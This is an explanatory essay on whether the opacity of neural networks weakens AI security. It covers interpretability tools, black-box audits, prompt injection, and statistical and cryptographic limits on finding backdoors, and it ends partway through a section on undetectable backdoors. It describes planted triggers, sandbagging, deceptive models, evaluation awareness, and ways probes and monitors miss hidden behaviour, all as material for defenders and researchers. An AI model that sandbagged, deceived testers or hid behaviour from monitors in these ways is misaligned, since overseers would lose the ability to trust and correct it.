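# Opacity as a security weakness in AI systems

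## What makes a model opaque and what its defenders need to know

The neural networks behind today's AI systems are opaque. Their developers can record every number inside them, but nobody can yet tell from those numbers how a network reaches its outputs. The security question is whether this ignorance makes AI systems harder to defend against misuse, hidden behaviour planted by saboteurs, and unintended faults. It is most pressing for large language models, the networks that run chatbots and software agents. Anthropic, a leading developer, opens its research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, by admitting that nobody really knows how these models work internally.

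Programmers write ordinary software as source code. If a bank's program has to refuse withdrawals above a limit, its code contains a line that compares the sum with the limit, and a reviewer can find, read and correct it. A language model contains no such line. Its developers write a fairly short program that specifies the arithmetic, fill the network with random numbers, and then train it. The network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training program measures the error and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the network can produce fluent prose and working code. These numbers, called weights or parameters, run into the billions and determine the model's behaviour. If the model refuses to help with a bomb, some arrangement of weights produces the refusal, but nobody wrote or documented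 that arrangement.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, because each unit does simple arithmetic, but not why that arithmetic produces the network's behaviour. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compared the work to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed and still have no idea how the plant works.

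Analysts of malicious software often have only a binary, the machine code that a computer runs, and work backwards from it to something a person can read. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters quotes early researchers on language models who described their aim in those terms. Comparing a model to a binary is a little too hopeful, because a compiler produced the binary from somebody's source code by known rules, whereas a trained network never had a source text to recover.

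### Opacity, secrecy and complexity

A model is opaque when people can record its weights and activations but cannot explain them well enough to predict what the model will do. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally for each input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Interpretability covers the research and tools aimed at explaining a model's behaviour from its weights and activations.

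A company can end the secrecy around a model by publishing its weights and training data, but the model would still be opaque. Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, or Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and inspect every weight, yet both remain largely unexplained. Secrecy can still make opacity worse. Researchers outside the big laboratories study downloadable models, and testingthewaters points out that they do not know whether their techniques work on commercial models with unpublished designs.

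Complexity alone does not make a system opaque. An operating system has millions of lines of code, more than one person can hold in mind, but each line is readable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers some evidence that size alone does not make a neural network unreadable either. Researchers had found almost no units they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes stayed broadly legible. InceptionV1 classifies images and is far smaller than a modern language model, so the result does not establish how readable large language models are.

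Opacity is different from unpredictability. A program that simulates a dice roll is unpredictable but fully transparent, while an opaque model may behave very consistently on familiar inputs, and its users can predict its behaviour from its record. But they can't base predictions on its mechanism, which would let those predictions hold when conditions change. Changed conditions matter most for security because an attacker can choose them.

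### What access gives

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, as a chatbot's customer can. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but a person who reads that reasoning still has only black-box access. White-box access means being able to read and alter the model's weights, activations and gradients. Gradients measure how much an output would change if a weight or activation changed slightly.

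Someone with "white-box" access to a model can read its weights and still not know how it works, despite what the term suggests. Reading the weights of Qwen3-32B at one per second would take about a thousand years, and the reader would know no more about what the model does than at the start. The access is still useful. Without understanding the computation, an engineer can follow gradients towards an input that causes a suspicious output, switch off part of the network and see what breaks, or compare a model's weights before and after someone modified it. People disagree about how much of this access outside auditors need.

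### Six tasks for a defender

A defender of an AI system has several jobs, and knowledge of the inside would help with each in a different way.

Spotting misuse is the defender's most routine task. Someone might ask the model for help with a cyberattack, perhaps using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The defender has to separate such requests from millions of harmless ones as they arrive. Filters that read the text can do much of this. Inspecting the model's internals might also give some indication of how it interpreted a request, which could reveal a harmful purpose behind innocent wording. Defenders can block a message once it is flagged, without understanding how the model works.

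Backdoors are hard to find by testing. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a chosen input or condition, called the trigger. Testers who do not find the trigger see a well-behaved model, and they cannot try every input because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>25</sup> sequences of just five tokens. Some defenders use trigger inversion, which searches backwards from a suspected bad output for the input that causes it, but they must first guess the output. If they understood how the model works internally, they could recognise the dormant mechanism in its weights without knowing the trigger or the output.

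Unintended flaws have no saboteur behind them and often go unsuspected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that because people cannot see the mechanisms inside a model, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. Reassuring test results may mislead, since a model might be sandbagging, or performing below its real ability in an evaluation. An algorithm that does a task and one that tricks people into thinking it does can also give the same answers in a test. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* that it would be nice to look inside and see which of the two a model has.

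An engineer can trace a crash in ordinary software to a line of code, but researchers do not understand why some jailbreaks of language models work better than others (Fortune, 2025). They can look for a pattern in the jailbreaks that work, but a pattern in the prompts only suggests a cause. Jack Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writes that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaving models often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decision. Transcripts alone may not be enough to determine either.

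Developers usually repair a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour it should show. This changes many weights at once, with no assurance that they include the ones causing the fault. Fortune also listed as a puzzle why fine-tuning for safety leaves inhibitions too weak to hold. A developer who knew which part of the network caused the fault could change only that part.

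After a repair, someone has to confirm that it worked, and testing the model only from the outside can be badly misleading. At Anthropic, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap studied models that other researchers had put through "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that the more general ones seem to work through something like a backdoor. A tester who only asked the models questions would have seen scores fall and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

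### Detecting and explaining

The tools for looking inside a model all start from its activations. Cammarata describes a unit in a language model that responds strongly to text about the *Titanic* and weakly to stories of other voyages or steam engines of the period. The unit's activation is a single number, which is high at the ship's name and near zero in unrelated text such as a soup recipe.

Such a unit is a neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define it as one computational unit in the middle of a processing block that recurs in every layer of the network. In the design they study, a neuron takes the list of numbers **x** that reaches the block for the current token and computes

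a = SiLU(**g**·**x**) × (**u**·**x**)

where **g** and **u** are lists of learned weights and SiLU is a fixed curve that lets large positive values through and flattens large negative ones to almost nothing. The neuron then adds a × **w**, with **w** another learned list, to a running total from which later layers read, the residual stream. The activation *a* can be positive or negative, and a neuron may do different things at its two ends, or poles.

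A probe is a small classifier that an engineer trains on activations to detect one property, such as a harmful request. Suppose the engineer runs a thousand harmful and a thousand innocent requests through the model and saves the activations **x** from one layer. A fitting procedure then looks for weights **v** and a constant *b* such that

p = σ(**v**·**x** + b)

comes out near 1 for the harmful requests and near 0 for the others, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A new request that scores 0.97 sets off an alarm. Some developers run probes of this kind in their products.

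The probe needs only some consistent difference between the two groups. It may pick up the model's own representation of danger, or it may pick up a rude tone that the harmful examples happened to share, in which case it will score well on similar examples but miss harmful requests that are phrased politely. Even a probe that has found the right signal does not show how the signal arises or what the model does with it. A detector supports the judgement that a case resembles earlier bad cases. An explanation would identify which computations produce the behaviour and what would happen if someone altered them, so it could also cover cases unlike any seen before.

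Shone and Dunlap identified neurons whose function they could interpret and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A defender who only needs to detect harmful text may therefore be better off with a classifier that nobody can interpret.

Two numbers describe how good a detector is. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. This rate matters because harmless cases are so common. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce ten thousand false alarms. The AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To compute either number, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. For hidden behaviour, they often create these cases by deliberately giving a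 model a known flaw. Such a test model is often called a model organism.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, goes after something nearer to explanation. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way of turning dense activations into sparse features that are easier to interpret. It is a second, smaller network, which an engineer trains to rewrite the activations **x** as a long list of features **f**, nearly all zero, and then to rebuild **x** from that list. A common form of the training objective is

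‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ f<sub>i</sub>

where **x̂** is the rebuilt version and no feature can go below zero. The first term punishes bad copies, the second punishes the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance. Given a sentence about meeting an old friend in France, two features might stand out, and people who look up other texts that activate them might name one "friendship" and the other "Paris", two of the concepts that Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* uses to illustrate the method.

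The names are human guesses, and a guess can seem plausible even when there is nothing to name. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They show that probes, SAEs and other interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, as scientists in other fields do.

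### How opaque models are at the end of 2026

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example of what researchers call a polysemantic neuron, one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. The favoured explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers must separate those concepts before they can interpret the network.

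Opinion has since moved partly back in favor of neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presented machine-written descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about as good as a human expert's on automatic measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features. Cammarata's essay of October 2026 went much further, estimating from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI estimated that only about 1.7% of neurons in the model it studied were interpretable. As Cammarata acknowledges, the new figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far down into weak activations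 the auditor looks. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both.

In November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the idea on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sub-networks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

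In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps produce the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated inputs but has one simple effect on the output. Its existing automatic description did not mention "John".

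These gains are real but fall well short of what a defender wants. The 2.9% rise in error is an average over ordinary text, so it would hardly change whether or not the discarded activations carried a backdoor that fires on one prompt in a billion. There are also very many parts to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even with a reliable label on each neuron, a defender would still need to work out how they combine.

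In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors still expects to find superposition in the residual stream, through which the neurons pass their results.

This probably explains why informed people seem to disagree so much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to *Media Monitor*. Cammarata is counting parts that have a sensible label, while Hilton's figure covers the workings as a whole, which are what matter under the definition of opacity given above. By that definition, the large models of late 2026 are still opaque, though less hopelessly so than most researchers believed two years earlier.

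Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted more modest goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim for a full understanding of models' mechanisms and now works mainly on catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing its causes. Part of the reason is that models may be getting harder to monitor from their outputs. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

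## The case that opacity weakens defence, and the case that testing makes up for it

People in the field often argue that opacity weakens defence, but they seldom write the argument out in full. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever defends a system has to anticipate the ways it can fail.
2. Tests reach only a sliver of the inputs the system could receive.
3. An attacker chooses the input, and can choose one that nobody tested.
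4. Knowledge of the mechanism would show the defender where to look.
5. Ignorance of the mechanism therefore favours the attacker.

Tests cover few of the inputs a model could receive, and attackers choose their own. Companies try to find weaknesses first by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model before its release, but a long list of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research that points to this problem with prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. In that research, agents trained on more of these attacks became easier to hijack.

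In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei applied the argument to jailbreaks. Developers can put filters on a model, but there are a huge number of ways to trick it, and they can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. If they could look inside the model, Amodei wrote, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge it has. Testers also can't trust a deceptive model's answers. Amodei compared questioning such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is plainly unreliable.

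Amodei hoped for something like a medical scan that would show a model's tendencies and weak points before release. In his essay, he wrote that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, although he bet that a dependable scan could take five to ten years.

Nobody can directly check whether knowing the mechanism would show defenders where to look, because nobody has that knowledge of a large model. The argument also leaves open whether defenders could get the same protection another way, whether they could repair a weakness after explaining it, and whether attackers would learn just as much from the explanation.

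### The dispute over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what defenders lose when they can't see inside a system. It defines an audit as a structured evaluation meant to identify a system's risks, and it lists five limits of audits done with only black-box access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading commercial models had little more than that. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living and had hoped to learn what more access would make possible, went through the list in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) and called every point wrong.

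Casper and colleagues first object that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors therefore rely on rules of thumb about which inputs matter, and these have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. O'Neil answered that auditors don't have to guess. O'Neil's firm, which works for companies or regulators, uses all the historical data it can get to examine how a system treated actual people. This method doesn't require auditors to understand the system. O'Neil considered such understanding a misleading goal anyway, because even the people who write algorithms don't really understand them.

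They also disagree about how much passing a test shows. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to pass them without fixing the flaw. O'Neil did not care how the system reasoned as long as it passed consistently, and recommended using several tests instead of one. Using several makes the audit harder to game, though a developer who knows all of them could still train the model to pass.

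O'Neil accepted the remaining three limits as facts but denied that they were flaws. An outside auditor can't study a model separately from the filters around it. Explanations are unreliable, and a language model's justification of its own decision tends not to match its actual reasoning. The auditor also can't offer much help with repairs beyond more training on the examples that failed, which may miss the cause and create new problems. This seems to have happened with the agents in Zorz's report, which got worse with extra training.

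In O'Neil's view, an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and finding out why is a job for the people who fix it. Combining the jobs would create a conflict of interest, because an auditor who also sells repairs has a reason to find repairable faults. This is a fair description of auditing, but the people who diagnose a failure or confirm a repair still need to know why the system failed.

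Casper and colleagues ask for white-box access, which is useful even to an auditor who doesn't understand the model. Such an auditor can still fine-tune it, for instance, which may bring out dangerous abilities that safety training had suppressed. They also ask for "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which can point to a problem without anyone examining the network's internals. Their evidence shows that black-box audits are weak, but it is less clear that opacity is the reason.

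Understanding how a system works becomes important when an auditor wants assurance that a fault is absent. Tests can prove that a black-box system has a fault by producing a failure, but no finite number of them can guarantee that it has none without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user, to illustrate how examining a model's internals could help. An auditor might worry that a model will answer conservatives and liberals differently. Without internal access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could train a probe to tell which kind of user the model is talking to. If no probe could do this, the model would have no information on which to base its pandering.

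That would be better evidence than many harmless conversations, but it still depends on a search that found nothing. A probe may fail because the information is absent, or because the auditor trained the wrong kind of probe or looked in the wrong layer. Casper and colleagues themselves call these methods imperfect, and conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access are "necessary but not sufficient for rigor".

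### One hiring tool, two kinds of fault

O'Neil's position is strongest in audits for discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to check automated hiring tools for bias before an employer first uses them and every year after that. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the law as a case study and treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test.

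Imagine a tool that sorts job applications and has passed 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants. The auditor starts by assuming that the tool passes both groups at the same underlying rate. On that assumption the expected difference is zero, and its standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 0.019

where 0.25 is the pass rate for all 2,000 applicants together. The observed difference of 0.10 is more than five standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce one that large in fewer than one audit in a million. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. The auditor's threshold for rejecting it fixes the rate of false accusations.

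The auditor would still have to ask whether the two groups differed in their qualifications. One reader of O'Neil's post similarly worried that historical data contain their own confounding factors. But reading the tool's weights would add nothing to the finding that the gap exists. Cen and Alur say that an auditor working from outside can also attribute the evidence to the system itself, reuse the same test after the developer replaces the model, and try the system on hypothetical applicants before anyone deploys it. They regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit and concede that it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

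Now suppose that a contractor who helped train the tool planted a backdoor, so that it passes any application containing a certain odd phrase. No honest applicant would write the phrase, so until the contractor uses it, the backdoor leaves no trace in the 2,000 records, and it would leave none in three million. If an auditor checked three million past decisions and found no failures of this kind, they could use a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases) to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a million. That rate applies to people like those in the records, but the tool would fail every time the contractor used the phrase.

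After the contractor uses the phrase, the data contain one more successful applicant, and somebody would need a reason to look at that particular application. An auditor could invent test applications instead, but would then have to guess what to put in them, which O'Neil hoped to avoid by using historical data. O'Neil was writing about harm to groups of people and did not discuss sabotage.

Usage data work well for detecting discrimination because the harm is common and the people affected appear in the records. Jailbreaks are an intermediate case. Many people try them, so a company that keeps logs will collect examples once a model is in use, but the first successful ones may already have done damage.

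### Several imperfect methods together

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once believed that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. By 2025 Nanda thought that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural testing would provide such safeguards against AI far more capable than people. On this view, critics of behavioural testing hold it to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

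Nanda's reasons apply to present models too. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers can't measure how much because they have no known correct explanation of the model to check against. A model seems to contain some clean structure along with many odd special cases, so even if a researcher has explained 99% of it, the dangerous part could be in the last 1%. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't read them with these tools. Nanda was therefore more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model has a fault than to show that it has none.

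Outside methods go beyond asking a model questions and reading its answers. A tester can have a second model read the first one's written reasoning, or question many copies of a model separately and look for contradictions. Testers also set up situations that tempt a model to misbehave when nobody appears to be watching. Nanda wanted defenders to combine such methods with internal ones, because even a mediocre check adds something if it fails on different cases from the others.

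The arithmetic supports this. Suppose an outside test misses 10% of bad cases and an internal check misses 30%. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

so the weaker check has removed 70% of what the stronger one let through. If the internal check misses every case that the outside test misses, the share stays at 10% and the internal check has gained the defender nothing. There is a price in false alarms as well. Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless cases will together flag nearly 2%.

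It is reasonable to hope that the outside test and the internal check will fail independently on accidental faults, but an attacker will look for inputs that get past both. Success rates measured on ordinary failures may therefore overstate how well the two work together against an attacker. The size of the overstatement depends on whether tricks that fool the outside test also tend to fool the internal check, which only experiments can settle.

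Internal methods can also improve an outside test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's evaluation awareness, which is its ability to recognise when it is being tested. The researchers used activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, and found this simple technique more effective than complex methods. A tester who can steer a model into treating a test as ordinary use can place more trust in the behaviour they observe. This requires some knowledge of the model's internals, but far less than a full explanation.

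### When the cause is known and the weakness remains

Prompt injection shows that defenders can know the cause of a weakness and still be unable to remove it. A recruiter's software might paste a candidate's CV into a prompt that tells a language model to score it. If the candidate has written an instruction into the CV, the model may follow it. David C explained the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

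SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, involves a similar confusion. People discovered in the 1990s that they could type database commands into an ordinary web form and have the database run them. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database can never treat that text as a command. But few websites had protected themselves by about 2010, when the attacks peaked, and safer habits spread only after a decade of breaches.

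Language models have no equivalent place to put the boundary. Developers can train a model to prioritise some text or mark other text as data, but David C regards these as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still described it as an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

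Someone who believes that opacity is the real weakness can object that knowing the design lacks a boundary is a shallow kind of understanding, because it doesn't identify the computations that make a particular model obey one planted instruction and ignore another. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) looked deeper, using probes to show that models judge where a text comes from more by its style than by its label. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about a text's source and 70% where they measured the most. A defender might use such measurements to detect attacks, but the design would still lack the boundary.

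Knowing the cause has still helped engineers see which defences to give up on. A list of forbidden phrases can't work when an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. David C advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary code outside the model. A model reading a stranger's email, for instance, should have only the privileges that its owner would give the stranger. Developers should also log failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

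OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends a similar approach, based on attacks against ChatGPT. The most effective attacks had come to resemble the manipulation con artists use, and detecting them with a filter is much the same problem as detecting a lie. So OpenAI added a check on the agent's actions. If the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

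Containment of this kind weakens the first premise of the argument from opacity, since it protects against failures that nobody anticipated. A cap on refunds limits the loss whether a customer-service agent gives in to a sob story or a threat, or fails in a way nobody has thought of. But every restriction makes an agent less useful, and people want agents that can do a lot on their behalf. Containment also does little when the harm lies in the answer itself, as with instructions for making a weapon. In such cases defenders still need to know what answers the model will produce and for whom.

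### Whether attackers would gain more

A good explanation of how a model works might help the people attacking it. Cryptographers have long faced a related problem. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened the principle to "The enemy knows the system being used."

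*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) examines what the AI community can learn from this tradition. According to the paper, secrecy helps in a narrow sense, since attackers must first work out how a hidden system operates. But relying on secrecy is a problem because outsiders can't examine the design, so its flaws remain and the owner feels safer than the facts warrant. The paper also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

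Keeping a design secret gives the defender a limited advantage over attackers, but an opaque model doesn't, because the defender doesn't understand how it works either. An attacker can often manage without that understanding, because one input that works is enough, and trial and error may find it. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by automated searches on openly available models and then worked on the closed ones. Those searches needed access to a model's internals but no explanation of how it worked. The defender has to worry about every input, so a general explanation should be more useful to the defender than to the attacker.

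Knowing about a flaw helps a defender only if the defender can act on it. When a cipher's key leaks, its users change the key and keep the cipher. A trained model has no such replaceable part, and retraining it is slow and may not remove the flaw. *The Pitfalls* mentions a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, because vulnerabilities in both are hard to fix. Security researchers usually tell a developer about a flaw privately and publish after allowing time for a repair, but prompt injection has no complete repair.

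The paper describes another problem with no good counterpart in ordinary security. Once people know which measure a system uses, they start to game it, and the measure becomes less useful. A company that published exactly how its misuse detector works could expect the same. Even people who accept Kerckhoffs's principle therefore have a reason to keep some details of a detector private, as long as the defence wouldn't fail if those details got out.

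Research can improve defences even when it shows that a weakness cannot be fully fixed. Organisations once released supposedly anonymous census records and film-viewing histories, and researchers repeatedly identified the people in them. Nobody has found a perfect method of anonymisation. But according to *The Pitfalls*, organisations now seem less willing to publish such data, and theorists have developed differential privacy, a framework for calculating some of the risks precisely.

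Auditors can have access that attackers don't. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors test a model through remote tools that don't release its weights, or in secure rooms on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Neither arrangement protects a model whose weights anyone can download, because attackers then have the same access as defenders.

### What the experiments should show

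Researchers can test both positions by comparing methods that examine a model's internals with methods that do not. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a sceptical essay, takes the hardest line against internal methods, arguing that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". If that is right, external methods should match or beat internal ones in most fair comparisons. If opacity is the main weakness, internal methods should do clearly better, especially when the tester does not know what to look for.

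| Kind of evidence | Expected if opacity is the main weakness | Expected if outside testing makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Models with planted backdoors | Methods that read the weights find backdoors when nobody has guessed the trigger or its effect, including well-hidden ones | Searches over inputs and outputs find about as many |
| Blind audits, in which investigators don't know the flaw | Teams with interpretability tools identify more flaws | Teams with only black-box access do as well for the same effort |
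| Monitors in deployed products | Checks on activations catch misuse that text filters miss | Text filters catch as much at the same false positive rate |
| Real models and incidents | Internal evidence reveals faults or causes that tests and logs had missed | Logs, users and outside researchers find most faults, and developers repair them without an internal explanation |

Differences in access complicate all four comparisons. If a team with full access to a model beats a team that can only send it prompts, the winners may have understood something about the model, or they may only have followed gradients, fine-tuned it or trained a probe that nobody can explain. To tell which, an experiment needs a third team with the same full access but no interpretability tools. If that team did as well as the one with the tools, the result would support wider access for auditors but give little support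 to the claim that understanding is what defenders lack.

If Nanda is right, a combination of methods should find more flaws than the best single method, because different methods miss different flaws. Researchers can't confirm this from each method's overall success rate. Two methods that each find 60% of planted flaws might together find anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how much their misses overlap, so researchers have to report which flaws each method missed.

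## What can be proved about finding hidden behaviour

Researchers can settle part of this dispute with mathematics alone. Statisticians can calculate exactly what a clean test record guarantees, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any practical inspection, even one that examines every weight. The cryptographic proofs apply only to particular kinds of model and attacker, and mostly not to ordinary language models.

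### What a clean test record guarantees

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from the kind a model will receive in use, and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is p, its chance of passing every test was (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The tester can reject any failure rate that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate left standing satisfies

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

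The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The rule of thumb for the hiring records comes from this formula. Medical researchers can use it when nobody in a small trial has a side effect, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the bound to eight public sets of test prompts. A model that produces nothing harmful on 520 prompts may still have a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one prompt in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set reviewed, the limit is one in 701. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a tester would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. Most of the sets are big enough to rule out a failure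 rate of 1%, but none is big enough to rule out a rate of one in a thousand.

As with the hiring records, the guarantee covers only cases like those in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers rarely tested in snow and then sold to someone who drives in little else. Suppose a dangerous condition turns up in a share ε of test prompts and a share δ of prompts in use, and it raises the average harm by L on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the harm in use from m random tests must, in the worst case, have an average error of at least

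(δL/4) × (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>

If the condition appears in one test prompt in 10,000 but in every prompt in use, and always causes the maximum harm, then 1,000 tests leave an error of at least 0.23. The condition would probably not appear in any of the tests, so a safe model and a dangerous one would produce the same results.

An attacker can make a trigger as hard to find by testing as they like by making it longer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>15</sup> possible triggers of three tokens. A tester who tries a million of them has covered one billionth of the total. Trying them all at a million guesses per second would take about 32 years, and adding a fourth token would make it take 100,000 times as long.

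This count assumes that a wrong guess gives the tester no information. But a model may change its output slightly when one of the three tokens is right, and the tester could then find the tokens one at a time, in at most 300,000 guesses. Trigger inversion relies on such hints, but Srivastava describes a family of models that give none. Each query to these models has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, however the tester uses the earlier answers, so the probability that m queries find a trigger is at most mε.

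### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

Inspectors who can read a model's weights don't have to guess which inputs trigger hidden behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether reading the weights is always enough to find a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

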